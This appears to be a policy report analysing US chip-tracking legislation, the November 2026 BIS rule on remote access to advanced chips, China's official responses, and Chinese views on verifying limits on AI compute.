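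American supporters of the bill play down the government's access to location data. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says the data stays with companies unless they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This accurately describes the ordinary reporting duty in the 2025 texts, but it omits the power to build a central register, which does not depend on any suspicion.

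The fund also puts the precision of a ping at about 50 miles (80 km), which seems optimistic. A signal travelling at 200 km per millisecond covers that distance in 0.4 milliseconds, and the IAPS one-way reading between Osaka and Tokyo was more than eleven times as long. Only a server very near the data centre, with a good connection, could give a reading that short. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters to expect a general, country-level location. The difference between 50 miles and a whole country is important to a Chinese ministry worried that an American register might reveal the site of a sensitive data centre, although an audit would reveal the exact address anyway.

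The bill would also apply only to exported chips, and the June amendment expressly excludes chips inside the United States. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a treaty later. It would be a useful start, but it would omit chips in American data centres, where much of the computing that a treaty would limit takes place.

No version of the bill requires **remote shutdown**. Drafts from August 2025 onward also include a clause on the subject. Under the June 2026 wording, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing here means a region lock).

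The bill does not prohibit kill switches, although the Action Fund claims that it "explicitly forbids" them. The clause prevents anyone from reading the section as an order to require a kill switch, but it does not stop Commerce from requiring one under another law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 may give Commerce that power, and the June text leaves its enforcement powers under that act intact. BIS already attaches conditions to licences, including the outside testing it demanded for the H200, and could probably try to add a start-up lock as another condition without Congress.

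The June text is also slightly weaker on security than the August draft. The August draft gave the same treatment to mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June text says "meaningfully undermine", so a small loss of security no longer counts. A Chinese security official could fairly object that the US government would decide what is meaningful.

**Access to users' data** is the weakest part of the charge. No version of the bill requires a chip to send out the models its owner trains or the data it processes. A ping needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply. The Action Fund points out that chipmakers already promote software that records each chip's power use and temperature, and that these records could show when a customer is training a model. This argument may persuade Americans more than Chinese officials, who might conclude that the existing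 software is also a risk.

The May 2025 text came closest to users' data in its provision on workload checks, which only ordered a study of whether such checks were feasible and reliable. Some checks reveal very little, while others could give a foreign government a good deal of information about a rival's research. The bill did not distinguish between them, and its only safeguard was a one-sentence requirement that Commerce "prioritize confidentiality" when it imposed new mechanisms.

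### The route to stronger functions

The fourth part of the charge, that tracking opens the way to more, depends heavily on the date. In July 2025 the bill before Congress told Commerce to look for additional mechanisms that would serve any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate. The bill also required officials to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work, and to impose whatever they found appropriate. Beijing could therefore find a path from tracking to remote control in the bill itself, without misreading an American think tank. Oddly, the CAC cited the call for tracking but left out the study, although it had this text available.

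Later drafts narrowed the path considerably. The items on workloads and on modifying chips were removed first, in August. The committee then changed "shall" to "may", so that Commerce could complete the study and take no further action. By June 2026 the bill had also dropped its open-ended reference to foreign policy objectives and added new purposes, such as protecting American technological leadership and responding to complaints from industry. One broad phrase still requires the study to cover any other method that Commerce thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of chips.

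The timetable is slow. If the act became law in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by the end of 2027 and the first study a year later. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. These would apply to chips exported or transferred after that, so the law would not require anyone to alter an H200 already running in Shenzhen.

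### Can chipmakers do it?

The CAC's second ground was that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. American companies argued for much of 2025 that the tracking technology was not mature. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that July. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated. They argued that the rules could cost too much and still fail to stop smuggling.

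Supporters responded by pointing to prototypes. Engineers had demonstrated location checks on Nvidia H100s that measured the delay in signals between the chips and servers in Google's ordinary cloud service. Two people told Reuters that Google was also already tracking the location of chips across its own data centres. The Action Fund quoted Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop".

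Part of the disagreement came from different readings of the bill. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that a major change to a chip's architecture takes two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's documentation showed the necessary cryptographic key already inside its processors, and one IAPS estimate put the work at as little as six months. Two to three years is plausible for new hardware, and six months for a software update. The drafts from August 2025 onwards fit the shorter timescale, since they do not direct Commerce to require physical changes to a chip for location checks.

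The trade groups had a better point about scale when they asked for proof "at a global deployment scale" first. A demonstration on H100s whose owners cooperated shows that the method can work, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips with poor connections or with owners trying to defeat it. The Action Fund called the demand a catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A staged introduction, starting in a few countries with high smuggling risk, would partly satisfy both sides.

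Cost is a less convincing objection. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above the cost of the smaller network that IAPS describes elsewhere, but far less than the $5 billion to $7 billion worth of chips that the Action Fund estimates were smuggled to China in 2024. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. With so few people, BIS would have to leave most of the checking to companies.

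Some data centres have no connection to outside networks, so their chips could not respond to a ping. The Action Fund replies that the bill allows audits and attestations instead. That works for an American company's secure site in Europe, but Beijing is very unlikely to admit American auditors to a site in China.

Nvidia has since undercut much of the case that chip tracking is infeasible. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its neocloud customers (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied in 2025 that there was any evidence of AI chip diversion, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers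 were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The announcement supports the CAC's claim about tracking but not its claim about remote shutdown. It also weakens Nvidia's earlier argument that software features controlled by the user are not hardware back doors. That argument is reasonable when customers can switch the features off, but customers who must run the software as a condition of buying chips have much less control.

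### Into the defence bill

The Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to advance the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) explains that the bill had gained new urgency a week earlier, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a disputed proposal to one is a good way to make it law.

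Two other bills were to be included with it in the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. At that stage, the tracking measure directed Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, much as in the committee's version.

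House Republicans then published the text of the defence bill, dated 8 December. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at 50% of the volume sold to users in the United States, and would require the Commerce Department to deny Chinese companies all licences for the most advanced chips. RIA's short report does not mention tracking. The bill still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

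The bill makes it harder to present tracking to Beijing as a neutral safety measure. Early versions promised that better security could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to America's partners, while China would see tracking arrive together with a ban on the best chips. The sponsors have also been open about the purpose. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said on the day of the vote, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

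### A reply that does not depend on the wording

The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the three bills in July 2026 without accusing anyone of planting back doors. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the embassy spokesman Liu Chang, who objected to "negative content about China" in the defence bill and warned of damage to supply chains. He told the United States to stop politicising trade and technology and to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The embassy chose to object to the denial of technology, which was the standard Chinese complaint about export controls and would have applied equally if none of the bills had mentioned tracking. Because Liu was answering three bills at once, his silence on back doors is weak evidence that officials had stopped worrying about them.

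A Chinese official could accept that the June text requires only an occasional ping, and that Commerce has no present wish to disable anything, and still object on security grounds. The official could argue that a rival government with the power to order tracking can add a start-up lock next year, when Chinese companies will already have built their systems around American chips. Congress could delete the clause on kill switches in any later defence bill. Foster has already proposed the lock, and the June text schedules a new study of improved mechanisms every year for three years after the first.

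This argument has some force because Washington reversed its H20 policy more than once in 2025 without a new law. A Chinese buyer has little reason to assume that a sentence about what Commerce is not directed to do will still apply throughout a data centre's working life.

The bill's revisions are evidence against Beijing's claim of a back door. In a little over a year, under pressure from the chip industry, its sponsors removed the most intrusive items and made requirements optional. American companies want to keep foreign customers, and a chip that the US government could switch off would be hard to sell in Saudi Arabia or Indonesia as well as in China. New legal requirements would also apply only to later exports. Changing a chip already in China would require installing new firmware, and a wary owner could refuse the update, though they would then miss security fixes.

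The argument also applies beyond this bill, because the US government could try to order an American chipmaker to add a hidden function whether or not Congress passes a tracking law. Defeating the Chip Security Act would therefore not remove the danger. A stronger clause that actually forbade kill switches would not remove it either, because the next Congress could repeal the clause. Besides inspecting the chip, a Chinese official who holds this view would need to know that no American agency could unilaterally change its firmware.

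## How has Beijing answered US rules on cloud reporting and remote access?

Cloud companies can identify their customers and report what they use without modifying chips or installing new firmware. China's complaint about back doors therefore does not apply to rules on rented compute, and Beijing's responses to these rules should show what else it objects to. Between January 2024 and November 2026, American policy moved from proposing that cloud companies report their foreign customers to requiring a licence to serve Chinese ones. Chinese ministries strongly condemned the licence requirement, but in their main statements of 2026 they did not say whether they would have objected to reporting alone.

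### From reporting to certificates

For years US export controls hardly restricted cloud computing. BIS decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore usually rent one in another country.

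BIS first tried to monitor this trade in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the Commerce Department when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This was the closest Washington has come to a pure reporting rule, though it would also have let the Commerce Secretary ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers from particular countries, if they were a source of hacking. BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office a year later.

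The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), used reporting for a different purpose, to enforce a cap on chip purchases. The rule controlled advanced chips worldwide, along with the weights (the learned numbers) of some advanced models, and offered exceptions to buyers who accepted conditions. Under one exception, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips outside a list of approved countries, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this promise also covered cloud access. For orders above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS wanted the promise before the first shipment. Another exception, for small orders, allowed each buyer 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Wiley's earlier alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Buyers had to notify BIS when they reached that limit, JD Supra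 reports.

MOFCOM condemned the rule on 13 January 2025, the day Washington announced it. The ministry called it an abuse of export controls, accused the United States of obstructing other countries' normal trade with China, and promised to protect Chinese interests. Beijing repeated the accusation about other countries' trade in almost every later response.

The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This gave Chinese companies a way to obtain advanced chips for their operations abroad, and a year later it was still unclear how many they had received, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The Commerce Department then issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already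 had.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), introduced by the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, for what almost everyone else calls AI. The rule is not limited to superhuman systems.

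The main licence requirement covers chips for data centres anywhere that give "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This is formally not a ban, because BIS will judge applications case by case. But according to the rule's summary, the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of such companies to train advanced models on American chips, which suggests that Chinese AI developers should not expect many approvals.

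"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The H200 has more memory but does arithmetic at the same speed, so the number is the same. A cluster of 758 H100s is small. It would need about five months at full speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and around a year at the speeds developers usually achieve. It would also draw slightly less than a megawatt, which is far too little to stand out in a satellite image, so BIS has to rely on paperwork to find it.

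A Chinese company cannot avoid the threshold simply by renting two smaller clusters from one operator. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. Together they exceed the limit, but the rule combines them only if the operator runs them as one system.

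The rule also applies to chips after their sale. If a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese AI developer, it then needs a licence from Washington, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, which is understandable given BIS's statements since 2009.

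The limit on serving Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs recommenders and also trains large language models, so its data centre operator would have to find out what ByteDance was doing with the chips, as well as who the customer was. An inspector checking an AI agreement would want much the same information.

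The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. BIS warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The rule also leaves chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

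BIS's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council and states that BIS wrote none of it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before.

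### The Nvidia scandal

The rule appeared during a political scandal. News organisations had reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Some American politicians and media outlets allege that she was a Chinese spy. This is unproven, and Jensen Huang told senators that he had not believed she was a spy during his dealings with her. According to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

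*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Nvidia affair and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections strengthened calls for tighter measures against China. Jensen Huang lost his post, then regained it after President Trump lobbied Nvidia on his behalf. Tim Scott opened the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

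The scandal helps explain the timing more than the content. Washington had been closing routes around its chip controls since 2023, and its guidance on Chinese companies abroad came months before the midterms. Remote access was also too large a gap for supporters of the controls to ignore. According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. If that is roughly right, cloud access mattered several times as much to Chinese developers as the smuggling that location checks are meant to stop.

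### The official answers

| Date in 2026 | Ministry and subject | Main objections | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | MOFCOM, on closing chip "loopholes" | Abuse of export controls on the pretext of national security; discrimination | None |
| 12 November | Foreign Ministry, on a Chinese university's reported purchase of H200s | Overstretched national security; discriminatory lists | None |
| 17 November | Foreign Ministry, on the remote-access rule | Overstretched national security; economic coercion; long-arm jurisdiction | "Necessary steps" |
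| 17 November | MOFCOM, on the remote-access rule | Overstretched national security; interference in trade with other countries; departure from the leaders' consensus | Countermeasures if Washington persists |
| 4 December | Foreign Ministry, on Jensen Huang's testimony | Ideological dividing lines; turning trade and technology into security issues | None reported |

The June statement was probably a response to the weekend guidance. MOFCOM's spokeswoman, He Yongqian, asked Washington to end its "discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report shows that, at the same press conference, she called a planned arrangement for mutual tariff cuts a correct step by the United States. MOFCOM was evidently keeping the chip dispute separate from the rest of the trade relationship.

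Beijing's most common complaint is that Washington overstretches the concept of national security. On 17 November MOFCOM used the verb *fanhua* (泛化, "to generalise"), according to the text in the Beijing News. English versions translate it as both "generalized" and "overstretched", so the difference between the two ministries' English wording is probably not meaningful. In using the phrase, Beijing concedes that a state may restrict some trade for security reasons but argues that Washington has gone too far.

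Each side can cite parts of the rule in its favour. It names specific dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, and its exemption for recommenders shows some effort to leave harmless uses alone. But for everything else above the threshold, the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. A data centre needs a licence if a Chinese company uses it to train a model that reads medical scans, while a company from a country outside the embargo list does not trigger that requirement, whatever it trains. Washington can correctly reply that a cluster suitable for medical models can also train a model for hackers, but this is equally true of clusters used by companies from any other country.

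American supporters have also made Beijing's case easier to argue. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule because it would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race". He also mentioned national security, but keeping a commercial and scientific lead is a much wider aim than stopping weapons.

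**Economic coercion** usually means threatening a country's trade to make its government change a policy. The remote-access rule does not require the Chinese government to do anything, so the phrase describes its treatment of China rather poorly. It fits the treatment of Malaysia or Thailand better, since the rule includes an open threat of trade penalties against those governments if they tolerate evasion. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of American interference in cooperation "between China and other countries". He may have been appealing to the five countries, though he did not address them directly.

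**Long-arm jurisdiction**, Beijing's term for US rules that bind firms and transactions outside the United States, is the most accurate of the three. A Malaysian company renting Malaysian servers to a Chinese customer now needs American permission, even if the American chips are in foreign-made servers. The American defence is that buyers of US technology accept US conditions, and that nobody has to buy Nvidia's chips. This is easier to accept for conditions the buyer knew about than for the remote-access rule, which changes what operators may do with chips they bought years earlier. Beijing objects to Washington's authority over the data centre, so the objection would apply equally to an order to report Chinese customers and an order to refuse them.

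The fourth complaint, which both ministries made on 17 November, was that the rule broke an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Straits Times explains that this refers indirectly to the trade truce. This complaint is the least based on principle and probably the easiest to satisfy, because a new deal between the two presidents could resolve it without changing how either side thinks about compute.

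In these answers, Beijing does not distinguish reporting requirements from denial of access. It does not mention the customer checks, the privacy of Chinese users or the information that operators would have to collect. This is only weak evidence that Beijing has no view on reporting, because reporters had asked about new restrictions, and a spokesperson responding to a ban has little reason to discuss the reporting requirements that come with it. Beijing has also never had to respond to a US rule in force that required reporting on cloud customers without restricting anything.

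### Two answers about diversion

The Foreign Ministry was more evasive about particular cases. On 12 November a reporter asked about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does extensive military research, had obtained H200 chips despite US controls. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and repeated the complaint that the US overstretches the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

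Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, and said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after visitors to a site found empty boxes where its computers should have been. Guo Jiakun responded the next day that China had stated its position many times and opposed turning trade and technology into political and security questions, according to *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026), a report by the Indonesian news agency Antara carried in Jawa Pos. In the remarks Antara quotes, he neither denied the smuggling nor offered to look into it.

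In a *Global Times* article on the hearing, *Absurd questions, political witch hunt* (2026), Liu wrote that Jensen Huang had stressed that he did not believe Nvidia chips were diverted to China. The words Liu quotes are narrower: Huang believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He could honestly say that even if Nvidia's chips were smuggled. The article also quotes Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who compared the hearing to the McCarthy-era witch hunts and raised concerns about racial profiling. His concern about profiling should be taken seriously, given how quickly an affair became an espionage story, but it does not answer the evidence about empty boxes.

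These evasions make verification harder. A government that wanted to show that chip tracking was unnecessary could investigate a reported diversion and publish the result. But Beijing does not recognise the US controls, so it would be odd for it to help enforce them. Its refusal to discuss smuggling is therefore weak evidence of whether it would report honestly under an agreement it had signed.

### Countermeasures on hold

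MOFCOM's threat on 17 November was the strongest language in the five statements. Its spokesperson promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but also called for a return to consultation. A week later, on 24 November, MOFCOM instead extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these materials for chips and military equipment. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 to retaliate for earlier chip controls, so letting the suspension lapse on 27 November would have been an easy way to retaliate against the new rule.

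Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, told reporters that Beijing was "having some patience" and understood that American agencies had "different practices". This wording allowed Beijing to keep Trump himself out of the dispute, even though his National Security Council had helped write the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further. The Straits Times, which reported both comments, adds that Xi has domestic reasons to want calm before a party congress in 2027.

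The ministries' statements were harsher than China's actions. Zhou's remarks suggest that Beijing may have been waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, but Chinese companies are already responding. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and foreign cloud services to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report that Liu cites, and Tencent may move as much as half of its Nvidia-related spending. These moves would reduce the amount of compute that any American reporting rule could cover.

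### Was reporting the first step to a ban?

Chinese officials have reason to distrust a customer-reporting duty because it would collect the information needed to enforce a ban on Chinese customers. To refuse those customers, the operator of a data centre in Singapore has to know which customers are Chinese, who ultimately owns them and how many chips they use. With those facts already on file, a ban would need only a new instruction, and the operator could cut off every Chinese customer within days. The same records could help to verify an agreement by showing which companies were training large models, but Washington could still use them to enforce a ban.

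The US steps did not lead to one another, although their order seems to support this suspicion. Washington proposed reporting in 2024, added certificates and caps in 2025, and required licences in 2026. But the 2024 proposal was never in force under Biden, and the administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so neither produced the customer records that a ban would need. Washington had also refused to sell its best chips to China since October 2022, before it proposed reporting. BIS describes the remote-access rule as "a logical extension of existing controls" on physical exports, and Washington would probably have reached the same rule if nobody had suggested reporting.

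The H200 decision also counts against the suspicion. In January 2026 Washington required customer screening that was meant, according to the Federal Register, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Chinese buyers who accepted the screening could get better chips, so monitoring came with more access. Beijing could answer that the access did not last, and that within the same year Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of similar chips abroad.

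The ban may lead to more reporting. The new rule cannot easily catch a company that rents 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, because no provider sees the total. To close this gap, a government would need all providers to report to one place. Chinese customers would then first encounter reporting as a way to enforce the ban, and Beijing would have good grounds to treat reporting and the ban as one policy.

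Under the rule, an American company can receive advanced chips in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian company needs a licence, as does a data centre that rents enough of those chips to a Chinese developer. Washington is therefore willing to accept reporting in place of permission when it trusts the customer. Data centres need decisions on their Chinese customers by 17 February to keep serving them, and the first decisions could show whether Washington will ever offer a Chinese company the same terms.

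## What do Chinese officials and scholars say about verifying limits on AI?

The documents setting out China's plans for AI cover testing, human control and fair sharing of technology at length, but the main ones do not mention any way for one country to check whether another is keeping to a limit on AI. These documents are better evidence of China's views on verification than its responses to American chip rules, which reveal little about whether it would let foreigners count its chips under a treaty it had signed. Chinese scholars go further than officials. At least one explicitly describes verification as a difficulty, and several propose exchanges of information that would be a modest step towards it.

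### Three policy documents

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The State Council Information Office, the government's press office, published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper with a section on military AI.

| Document | Checks on AI | Compute | Limits on supply |
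|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Tests that depend on the level of risk; AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Nothing on verification between states | Not mentioned | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk testing, tracing of AI services, mutual recognition of safety assessments. Nothing on verification between states | More data centres and a unified standard for computing power | Calls for the removal of technology barriers |
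| White paper, section on military AI, November 2025 | Human control, quality control and a system for responding to risks. Nothing on verification between states | Not mentioned | Promises work to eliminate "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" |

In the 2023 initiative, China asks AI developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, which is the closest the initiative comes to verification. The natural body to enforce this would be the developer's own government, and foreign inspectors have no role. China also supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, but does not suggest that it should carry out inspections.

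China published the initiative in the same month that BIS extended its chip limits to the A800 and H800, so the complaint about coercive measures almost certainly covers American export controls. A limit that both countries accepted would not be unilateral, and the wording does not rule one out. The demand that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI could be a bigger obstacle to an agreement. A treaty that froze every country's compute at today's level would preserve the American lead in advanced chips, and Chinese negotiators could quote this passage against it.

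The 2025 action plan, which appeared five days before the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20, treats compute as infrastructure. China wants more of it, especially for poorer countries, and wants a unified standard for measuring and describing it. Inspectors would need a standard like that, because TPP is an American measure, and two governments that counted operations differently could honestly disagree about whether a training run had crossed a limit. But the plan lists the standard alongside clean power and data centres, and the standard is probably meant to make equipment from different suppliers work together.

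The plan also includes platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, which could let a regulator in Brazil, for example, accept test results from a laboratory in Shanghai without repeating the tests. This saves work between countries that trust each other's laboratories, but China and the United States do not, so they would need verification.

Beijing has kept this position since. On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation. Its measures include better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). In a speech in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping asked countries to set up laws, "technological monitoring", early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Such monitoring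 could in principle include compute, but in the remarks quoted in Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xi did not connect it with checks between countries.

In Chinese plans, compute is something to supply and hardly ever something to limit. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, offers a reason in the Chinese version of a June 2026 report from Tsinghua University. He contrasts two routes to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. The American route, he writes, concentrates compute in a few companies that push their models as far as possible, while China treats networks of compute as general infrastructure and spreads them through the economy. A government that thinks of compute as it thinks of roads or electricity has little reason to ration it. The only limits on compute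 in Lu's essay are US export controls, which he says Washington uses to keep its rivals a technological generation behind.

### Inspections that China already accepts

In the white paper, China does not address verifying limits on AI, but it supports verification in other areas of arms control. It calls for a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism" and supports negotiations on an internationally verifiable treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. It also reports that six monitoring stations in China have gained certification since 2016 under the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

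Chemical weapons inspections are the most useful precedent. According to the white paper, international inspectors had made 701 visits to Chinese sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, or about 25 a year since the treaty took effect in 1997. Of these visits, 508 were to civilian industrial plants. China claims to have declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member.

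Inspectors visit commercial chemical plants to check that nobody is diverting ordinary chemicals to weapons, while the owners try to protect trade secrets. Inspectors in commercial data centres would face a similar problem, since most AI chips are used for civilian work and the owners would not want foreigners to learn more than necessary. Beijing has no blanket objection to foreign inspectors in Chinese companies.

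But those inspectors work for an international organisation that applies the same rules to all its members. They also enforce a ban on weapons that China says it does not want, whereas a limit on AI would restrict a technology that China wants very much.

The white paper is far more guarded about nuclear weapons. China wants each country to decide voluntarily how transparent to be, and considers openness about intentions and policies more useful at present than any other kind. Its main example is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China says the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep and verifiable cuts, and the others would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". This position makes sense for China because a country with a smaller arsenal has more to lose by showing an opponent what it has. China could easily take the same position on compute and ask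 the country with the most advanced chips to accept limits first.

Chinese officials' views on verification would depend heavily on whether they came to see a large data centre as more like a chemical plant or a missile base. The white paper covers AI, cyberspace and outer space in a chapter on new fields of security, and none of the three sections mentions verification. China promotes a draft treaty against weapons in space, which it first submitted with Russia in 2008, but the white paper does not mention how compliance would be checked. Beijing may therefore normally leave out verification in fields where it is still arguing about the rules.

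The white paper also suggests that China would distrust compute limits presented as a kind of nonproliferation. In it, China accuses a "handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of nonproliferation, and opposes export controls "as a tool for decoupling". China took this complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021 in a draft resolution on peaceful uses of technology, and the Assembly has adopted further versions since. Chinese diplomats have spent years arguing that nonproliferation can be a cover for denying countries technology, and they would probably suspect the same of a proposal that started from rules on who may own chips.

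### The AI dialogue with Washington

China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two governments reached before the 2026 talks. Counting chips could not verify this commitment, because it concerns military command.

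The dialogue then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but gave no agenda.

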